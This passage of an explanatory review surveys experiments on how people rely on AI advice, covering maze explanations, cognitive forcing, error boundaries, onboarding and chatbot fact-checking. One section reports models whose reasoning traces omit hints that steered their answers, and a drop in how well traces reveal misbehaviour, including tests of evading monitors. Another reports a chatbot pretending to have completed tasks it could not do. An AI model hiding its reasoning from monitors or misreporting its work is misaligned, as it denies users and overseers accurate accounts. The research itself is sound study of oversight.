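One study tried to make mistakes impossible to miss by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The result shows that people act on an error once they see it, which supports the third premise of the argument for explanations. But it doesn't show that a real AI could produce such a display, and a program that can detect where a path crosses a wall can also reject the path by itself.

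The last study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for one described in words. These results again match the theory, although 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

### Making people think first

People may not check an AI's answer even when checking takes little effort. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a case before or while they see the advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgments. In the cost-benefit account, forcing increases the effort of accepting advice blindly, whereas a verifiable explanation reduces the effort of checking it.

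Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested explanations of this kind with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for four replacements. When the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, so people could have caught the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

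Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The others got one of three forcing designs:

- They made their own decision first and could then revise it.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The three designs had similar effects, so Buçinca and colleagues combined them:

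| | No AI | Advice immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI to a wrong ingredient, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points when people chose the ingredient. On the full decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. Even with forcing, people given wrong advice did much worse than people who had no AI.

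Overall accuracy did not improve either. The AI's advice was wrong for one meal in four, and the figures for ingredients imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three from about 72% to about 67% (our calculation). People corrected more of the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, which was three times as common. The AI alone, at 75%, would have been more accurate than every group.

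Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not statistically significant. The paper's claim of a trade-off between popularity and effectiveness depends more on a correlation: when the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they trusted and liked least.

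Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. In the higher-scoring half, forcing cut over-reliance on the ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the other half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think hard and could widen the gap between them and others. The evidence for this is thin, because when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredients by 21 points in the higher-scoring half and 17 in the other half, and the paper does not test whether these gains differ.

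Evaluative AI goes further than any of these designs because it presents evidence without a recommendation to accept. Fok and Weld count it as a form of cognitive forcing and think it could help people avoid fixing on one answer too early. They expect it to take more time and effort, and suggest that easily verified explanations would reduce both.

### People who choose not to look

People sometimes avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender that was issuing real $10,000 loans. An AI predicted which borrowers were likely to default. Some participants received a fixed bonus, and others received one only if the loan was repaid. The amounts were 50 cents and one dollar, according to Altiorem's summary of the paper. The sample was 2,512 people, according to Recruiting News Network.

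Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes the December 2025 version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the scores and less likely to ask for the explanation. Altiorem puts the difference for explanations at 8.8 percentage points.

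The explanation could reveal that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or not white. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the profitable recommendation, so those who stood to gain from following it had a motive not to find out. When another version replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, had planned to use odd and even phone numbers as these details.

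Pay therefore explains part of the avoidance, but probably not most of it. If more than half of all participants skipped the explanation and the groups differed by only about nine points, most of the skipping had other causes, such as the effort of reading. The explanation was useful for judging whether the AI was fair, but it would not have let anyone verify whether a borrower would repay. When a system relies on people with a stake in the result to check its fairness, they may not do so.

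A second experiment by Chan concerned accuracy alone. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year employment gap. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had grounds to discount the rating if it depended on the gap. But they were willing to pay 25.6% less for it. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning.

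This is a problem for the cost-benefit account, which depends on people having at least a rough idea of what an explanation is worth. It also suggests that Fok and Weld's claim is too strong. Someone who knows about the certificate could use the AI's reason to work out which way to adjust the rating, even though the reason would not prove that the borrower will repay. An explanation of the AI's reasoning can therefore help a person who knows something relevant that the AI does not, even if she can't use it to verify the answer.

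### Are checkable tasks the ones where people need help?

Critics could object that verifiable explanations work only where they matter least, because a person who can easily tell whether an answer is right may not have needed the AI. The results on easy mazes support this objection, since the drawn path did not reduce over-reliance there.

Many answers, such as the path through a hard maze, take a long time to find but little time to check. Fok and Weld point out that psychologists had already found something similar in groups of people. When a group works on a Sudoku or a mathematical problem, one member with the right answer is often enough, because she can demonstrate it to the others if they know enough to recognise a correct solution. On questions of judgment, nobody can demonstrate the answer, so the group has to settle for agreement.

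A stronger objection is that a computer can do many of these checks itself. Software can test whether a path crosses a wall, or whether a colouring breaks the rule, faster and more reliably than a person can. For such tasks, developers should automate the check and show people only the answers that pass. A person helps when the check needs knowledge or perception that the software lacks. For example, if an AI fails to recognise the rice on a plate, a person can notice that rice is missing from its list of ingredients.

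Much of the advice people want from AI can't be checked quickly. At the time of the decision, no one can know whether a borrower will default or a prisoner will reoffend, and two applicants with identical records may turn out differently. Fok and Weld argue that researchers should not call it over-reliance when a person follows a better-informed AI that happens to be wrong in such a case. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever partner was more likely to be right. An explanation could help the person do that, but it can't show how the case will turn out.

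When people can't easily check the AI's answer, explanations may only persuade them. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, whose merits are also hard to verify. Advice with an explanation may have led to worse decisions than a recommendation alone.

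The maze and meal experiments had clear right answers by design, and they leave out much of what makes real advice difficult. The AI was simulated, and its explanations always contained a visible sign of the error. A real system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, or a bad one for a right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations and low stakes, and that some participants enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to check.

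The sessions also lasted only about 15 to 20 minutes, and the AI made a mistake in one case out of four or five. Someone who uses a much more accurate system every day for a year might see one error in a hundred cases. Most of her checks would take time and find no error, and these experiments can't show how long she would keep checking.

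## Experiments: teaching people where the AI fails

Someone who cannot check every answer could focus on the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. To do this, she needs to know its general pattern of failure, which an explanation of one answer may not reveal. She doesn't need to know how the AI works. A driver who has noticed that his autopilot struggles on winding roads knows when to watch it, even if he doesn't know why it struggles there.

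### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, call this pattern the AI's error boundary. It is the line between the inputs that the AI handles correctly and those that it does not. As a function:

f: (x, h(x)) → {true, false}

Here x is the input, h(x) is the AI's recommendation, and f is true when the recommendation is correct. The person uses her own mental model of the boundary to decide on which inputs to trust the AI. Where her model is wrong, she relies on the AI too much or too little.

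Bansal and colleagues expected people to learn a boundary more easily if it was simple and regular. Suppose a hospital's model fails on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure. A boundary that covered only the younger group would be simpler because it takes one clause to describe instead of two. It would be regular if the model failed on everyone in that group and on nobody else. If the model got a tenth of the group right, the rule would have exceptions. Some exceptions arise because the person and the AI receive different information, so cases that differ for the model look identical to the person.

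To test this, the researchers built a game in which crowd workers inspected objects on an assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, Marvin recommended "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button that gave the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The game chose at random what made an object defective, so workers couldn't learn to inspect the objects themselves. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed, and they saw the result after every choice.

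Most workers gradually improved. One worked with a version of Marvin that failed on every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes before about the 45th object. So even a rule with two conditions and no exceptions took her dozens of rounds to learn.

Workers earned more when the boundary had one clause, such as "red and square", than when it had two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

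How consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule also mattered. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on any others. Workers still learned when to trust it, though with more difficulty. In another version, it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, and the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

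The payoffs may partly explain that last result. When Marvin never failed outside the rule, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents each time. With a 15% failure rate, accepting earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so workers lost little by pressing the button every time. The experiment also had only 25 workers in each condition, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam. Some of those people may have tried and failed to learn the rule, which would make learning look easier than it was.

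### Updates that undo what people have learned

Once people have learned an AI's error boundary, a more accurate version can make the team worse by moving that boundary. In Weld's autopilot example, an update lowers accuracy on highways from 100% to 95% and raises it on winding roads from 70% to 95%. If half of all situations occur on each kind of road, the autopilot's average accuracy rises from 85% to 95%. But if the driver catches every error on winding roads and none on highways, the team goes from making no errors to making them in 2.5% of situations.

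*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short paper that uses the same assembly-line game, shows this with real people. Workers learned to work with one version of Marvin and then received a more accurate one. For some, the new version failed on only a subset of the old failures, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and these teams improved. For others, the new version failed on objects the old one had handled correctly. These teams did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to learn a new boundary.

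Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure and reduce the problem. An update's compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which counts all errors alike. The proposed retraining objective adds a penalty for new errors:

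L(new version) + λ × D

D, called dissonance, is the new version's loss on only the cases the old version got right. With λ = 2, an error on such a case counts three times as much as an error on a case the old version also got wrong. Training therefore favors avoiding new errors, even if some old ones remain.

On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Changing λ let them trade accuracy for compatibility, and some of the resulting models were more compatible and still accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that a higher λ will probably lower the new model's accuracy because it forces the model to make predictions like the old one's.

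A high compatibility score doesn't guarantee a safe update. Suppose there are 100 highway situations and 100 on winding roads, and the old autopilot handled 170 of them correctly. If the new one makes five errors on highways but still handles every winding-road situation the old one did, its compatibility is 165/170, or 97%, yet it causes all the accidents in the example. The score counts every new error equally, but the team is harmed by errors in situations where the person has stopped watching. A developer who knows which situations those are could give errors in them more weight.

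### Telling people where the AI fails

A developer can tell people where the AI fails instead of leaving them to find out by losing money. Developers may not be able to simply fix a weakness they know about. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) explain in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that new training data can be expensive, and that practitioners often find that fixing one failure causes another somewhere else.

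An experiment with 225 crowd workers tested behaviour descriptions, which are short statements of how well an AI performs on a particular group of cases. The three tasks were spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw a simulated AI's answer, and a third saw the answer and, when the case belonged to a group on which the AI was weak, a description as well.

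Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one weak group and one of five from another. For reviews, the weak groups were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, one weak group was two kinds of wren that the AI confused with each other, and the other was two kinds of woodpecker. A description might state that the AI was 20% accurate on a type of item, or that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

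The descriptions helped most with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on them than people working alone, and adding the descriptions eliminated this drop. Across all the birds, the team with descriptions did better than either the person or the AI alone. On satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate without help, the descriptions made no measurable difference.

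On the reviews, people with descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people without any AI. But they were less accurate than the AI alone, and they did no better on the two groups of reviews where the AI was weak. Their gain came from the ordinary reviews, on which they followed the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions made people more willing to trust the AI on everything else. In both tasks with an overall gain, it was statistically significant only compared with people who had no AI. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that descriptions improve overall accuracy more than the AI's answer alone does.

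The reviews also show how little people may use such information. A review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right on 20% of some group, the opposite answer is right on 80%. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on both weak groups and copied it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 reviews right (87%) without reading any of them, compared with the AI's 22 (73%). People presumably didn't think of this, or didn't believe the figures. Knowing that the AI is probably wrong helps most when people have a better answer of their own. They could identify the woodpeckers themselves, but had little idea what a fake review looks like.

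A label that puts the AI at 20% accuracy on one type of item is a rough confidence score, but Cabrera and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary one. *Beyond Predictions*, by Behzad and colleagues, made a similar comparison with 272 people who predicted incomes. Some saw the AI's confidence score, others saw how accurate it was on similar cases, and others saw only a statement that it was 80% accurate. All three improved people's performance, even the single overall figure, so a gain over bare advice needn't mean that people had learned where the AI fails.

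Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that people managing a changing system did better when they received an explanation of the AI's weaknesses. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites their work to support the view that guidance should be particularly useful when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases.

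### Onboarding

A description on the screen helps only if the system recognises that the case belongs to a group the AI handles poorly, but a person who has learned these groups beforehand can recognise them herself. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces a training session that teaches people such groups without needing an expert to write the lessons.

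The method starts from records of how people decide alone and when they choose to use the AI's answer. An algorithm then searches for clusters of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each cluster. The algorithm looks for counterexamples, such as a case outside the cluster that fits the description, and the language model uses them to revise the description. It revised one description from highways at night in various weather to clear and uncongested highways at night.

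In the session, the person first makes a decision about an example from the cluster and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description, advice to use or ignore the AI on such cases, and a gallery of more examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

The researchers tried this on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In one task, people looked at blurred photographs of roads and decided whether they contained a traffic light. In the other, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects. They saw GPT-3.5's answers and one-sentence explanations. While they worked, some people also saw advice to use or ignore the AI.

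| | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Team, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Team after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Team after onboarding, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Team with advice on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Team after practice with feedback, no descriptions | 80.4% | – |

Onboarding raised the team's accuracy on the traffic-light task by 5.4 points compared with no onboarding, making the team more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The gain was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds on average instead of 7.8.

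It is less clear that the descriptions caused the gain. Mozannar and colleagues note that practice without descriptions did not produce a significant gain. But people who practiced without them still reached 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference between training with and without descriptions is about what chance could produce with groups of this size. Practice on well-chosen examples may explain much of the improvement.

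On the MMLU questions, onboarding had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5's convincing explanations and the wide gap in accuracy between people and the AI. The gap matters because a person who is right on about half of the questions gains little from learning that the AI is weak in some subject. Even if the AI's accuracy falls to 55% in that subject, she should probably still accept its answer.

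The descriptions may also have been at fault. In the paper's example screen, GPT-3.5 is asked which trait a child is likely to inherit from his father, and it correctly picks a gap between the teeth. The recommendation on the screen is to ignore this answer, because the AI is often wrong on topics "such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". People could hardly learn where the AI fails from a group this broad.

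### Learning from results

Without lessons, people have to learn the error boundary from experience, as they did in the assembly-line game. Outside a game, the results are noisier and people may be slower to learn from them.

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues varied whether people could see how an AI reached its prediction and whether they learned the true outcome afterwards. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. The 2021 version, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, reports that seeing the AI's reasoning produced no robust increase in trust, while learning the outcome had a larger and more reliable effect. But the researchers found that both had only modest effects on how well people predicted, and they conclude that more trust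 doesn't always bring an equally large improvement in performance.

That makes sense if feedback mainly taught people that the AI was good on average. To gain more, they needed to work out which dates it misjudged, and a single surprising outcome gives little evidence of that.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice from their patients' results that an AI was wrong. The 223 participants, recruited online, imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. An AI had classified 30 of their 60 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

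The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever the AI's label. In the second, with 118, the drug was useless and 70% recovered either way. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates:

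| | Gave the drug: "high" patients | Gave the drug: "low" patients | Rating: "high" patients | Rating: "low" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that works | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients the AI had called highly sensitive, and believed the drug worked better for them. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked physicians how reliable the AI seemed. The answers didn't predict how often physicians gave the drug.

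It is understandable that the physicians kept some faith in the labels, because they saw so few patients. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones. Even if exactly 70% of each group recovered, a statistician with that few patients could not rule out a true difference of 25 points, which is more than the 18.5-point difference in the physicians' ratings.

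Their belief in the useless drug is harder to excuse. The average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, which is enough to rule out an effect of 30 points, let alone 67. For the "high" patients, the average rating in both experiments was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians judged the drug by how often its recipients got better and paid too little attention to how often the others did. (These calculations are made from the paper's averages.)

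The AI may not have caused that mistake. People commonly overestimate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and neither experiment included physicians who worked without the AI's labels. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public, using a classification that they did not explicitly attribute to an AI. They acknowledge that the task was artificial, and that deferring to a classification system may be reasonable when a person knows nothing about the disease. The instructions didn't mention whether anyone had validated the AI, and physicians might have examined the results more closely if they had known that it was experimental.

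The experiments show how advice can distort the evidence people learn from. Physicians gave the drug to nearly all the "high" patients in the first experiment, so the average physician saw only about three of them go untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. A lender who rejects every applicant an AI labels risky has a worse version of this problem, because she never finds out which of them would have repaid. Similarly, the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia records arose from the treatment those patients had received.

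### Boundaries of general-purpose models

Teaching people where an AI fails is most promising when the AI does one task, fails on a few recognisable kinds of case and seldom changes. General-purpose language models mostly lack these properties. The measurements described earlier also show that people cannot rely on how hard a task seems to them to guess where such a model will fail.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether teaching improves those guesses. Users learned descriptions of a model's failures and then tried to predict its errors on MMLU questions. Their predictions became more accurate in ten subjects and less accurate in four. If teaching had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time, so the count of subjects alone is weak evidence. According to the paper, part of the difficulty is that a user may know the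 description of a failure but not recognise a question that fits it.

The paper also proposes judging such teaching by how well users predict the AI's errors instead of by the team's accuracy. This is a sensible way to test whether the teaching worked, because a team may fail to improve either when the person learned nothing or when she learned where the AI fails but had no better answer. The team's accuracy can't distinguish these cases. But a hospital or a bank still needs to know whether decisions improve, and better predictions don't guarantee that.

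Ordinary use may not teach people much either. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations in which users asked a chatbot for something it couldn't do. Sometimes it refused or qualified its answer, which gave the user some information about its limits. In other conversations it steered the user to a different task, attempted the request without mentioning any limitation, or pretended to have done it. A user who didn't check a pretended result would wrongly learn that the chatbot can do the task.

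Updates make all of this harder. A hospital that rents access to a language model can't use the retraining objective, because it doesn't control the model's training. It can keep a set of its own past cases, run each new version on them and list the kinds of case on which the model has got worse. Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving users new descriptions whenever the model changes. Staff would then have to unlearn the old ones, and having to do this hurt the performance of workers with the incompatible Marvin even when the rule involved only a few coloured shapes.

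## Experiments: language models that explain themselves in prose

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These explanations pose two problems that highlighted words do not. A language model can write a coherent argument for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, so the explanation may look no different when the AI is wrong. The argument may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer, in which case it won't reveal a flaw in that process.

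### Stated reasons and real reasons

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently influenced it, so a faithful trace would mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes such tests by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), in which models often followed a hint without mentioning it.

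How often a model acknowledges the hints that influenced its answers depends on the test. Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, did so 39% of the time. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reported 59% for the same model and only 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for R1, and attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even at this highest rate, about one in four influenced answers doesn't mention the hint.

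Hints are artificial, and a trace that mentions one may still be wrong about everything else. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for unfaithful traces without planting hints, and finds some that omit important parts of the model's decision. It also cites work in which models answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

A rationale that omits the model's real reason is a bigger problem in some tasks than in others. As Fok and Weld pointed out, it hardly matters for a path drawn through a maze, because a person can check the path directly. But suppose a language model rates a pneumonia patient as low-risk because of her asthma, and its rationale mentions only her age and normal blood pressure. The doctor can't see that the model counted asthma as lowering her risk, and so may miss the mistake.

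Developers also read reasoning traces, usually with the help of software, to detect misbehaviour. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well traces reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI adds that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Those tests concern hidden misbehaviour more than honest mistakes, but they give users no reason to assume that traces become more dependable as models improve.

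### How often people follow a chatbot's wrong answer

People often follow a chatbot's faulty advice without any specially designed explanation. Shaw and Nave (2026) found that participants followed faulty advice on 79.8% of the trials in which they had consulted the chatbot. The chatbot may have changed a smaller share of answers than that, because some participants would have given the same wrong answer by themselves. Participants also chose when to consult the chatbot, and presumably did so more often when they were unsure.

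Capraro and colleagues (2026) chose questions that the model gets wrong. This is an efficient way to study whether people catch errors, because an ordinary sample might contain very few. But it can't show how much harm the model's advice does in normal use. If a chatbot is wrong on 2% of someone's questions and she accepts 80% of those wrong answers, they mislead her on at most 1.6% of her questions. If she accepted wrong answers at the same rate in an experiment where the chatbot was always wrong, they would mislead her on up to 80% of the questions.

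Nor can wrong answers alone measure discrimination, since someone who rejected everything the chatbot wrote would never follow one.

### Reasons, sources and verdicts

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on fact-checking. People who read a model's explanation tended to accept its verdict even when it was wrong. People who read passages retrieved from a search did not have this problem. Showing explanations for both sides also reduced over-reliance, but made people more likely to reject right answers.

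*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of several features of a chatbot's response separately. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contained contradictory statements. Contradictions help readers notice that an answer may be wrong, but a more fluent model may produce fewer of them without making correspondingly fewer mistakes.

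Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. People's confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely when the wording expressed as much uncertainty as the model's internal probabilities implied, but this benefit came from putting the confidence score into words rather than from explaining the answer.

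In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed different people different parts of an AI's output to test which parts help. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while unaided raters averaged 75.1%.

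The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters. One group of raters judged such sentences without help, and nine other groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different displays.

People who saw only search results and selected quotations improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly. On the sentences it had judged incorrectly, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%, on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but significantly lowered it on those the AI had judged incorrectly. The two effects offset each other, and people with the full output were not significantly more accurate overall than people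 without help.

A quotation can still be useful when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right evidence but misjudged it. The reader can then reach a different conclusion from the same text. Showing her the AI's reasoning and verdict encourages her to accept its conclusion instead.

One display, a debate, showed a complete argument that the sentence was accurate beside another that it was inaccurate. The debate did not help raters when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored it. In earlier research they review, debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not. In another study they cite, an AI critic did not help a team outperform the AI alone.

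In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, and the full output with a confidence score lowered it. This fits the theory section's result that persuasion does harm when the person is the better partner.

Jain and colleagues did achieve complementarity by dividing up the work. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of raters who had quotations decided the rest. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

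### Two candidate answers

If people see more than one possible answer, the correct one might be on the screen even when the AI's first choice is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini and 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. Excluding one set that was too easy for the AI, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%.

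Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions where it was least confident. On the 122 test questions of this kind, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but their averages don't fully support that, because people did not become less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. It is clearer that most of the gain came from adopting right answers. They did find examples of harm in individual responses, where participants fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was correct.

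A second method split each question into smaller ones and had people answer the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with reading long texts and searching for facts, but failed completely at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI would write smaller questions about the gardening advice and never ask whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

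The study was also too small to establish a benefit from combining people's and the AI's answers automatically. The best method scored 0.4 points higher than the AI alone, and the researchers estimate that they had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

### Shi and colleagues' safety judgments

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) improved both methods and tested them on a larger set of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Other items tested factual and cultural knowledge, reasoning, and fairness. The safety-judgment example in the theory section uses their results for unaided people and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

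The "person" in that example is a committee of three, and its answer is the majority answer. On the held-out test items, individual raters averaged about 59% accuracy, against 64.6% for the committees (the 59% is calculated here from the paper's results by dataset). A person working alone would therefore have been a weaker partner than the example suggests.

The choice of tasks also favours human contributions. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they most often rejected datasets because the AI was already too accurate. It scored about 96% on two of the rejected datasets, so people could have corrected it on at most 4% of items. The comparable figure for Sonnet on the datasets the researchers kept was 12.7%.

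In some tasks, these disagreements revealed an identifiable weakness in each partner that the other could have corrected. On household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also unnecessarily refused 15 tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet unnecessarily refused only one that people accepted.

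In the first form of assistance, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Because people in the earlier study had fixated on the first suggestion, Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and hid the AI's confidence.

The second form used Gemini 3 Flash to divide an item into subtasks. Gemini answered each subtask several times, and the agreement between its answers served as a measure of confidence. It filled in the high-confidence answers, which the rater could edit, and left the others blank. It then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review. To avoid the gardening problem, Gemini also had to explain how each subtask related to the overall question.

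The results below are for committees on all 3,957 items. Gemini's accuracy alone and both figures for the oracle with assisted people follow from the paper's other numbers:

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong: people without help → with help | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
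| Items the AI got right: change with help | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Oracle with unaided people | 78.0% | 76.6% |
| Oracle with assisted people | about 72% | about 71% |

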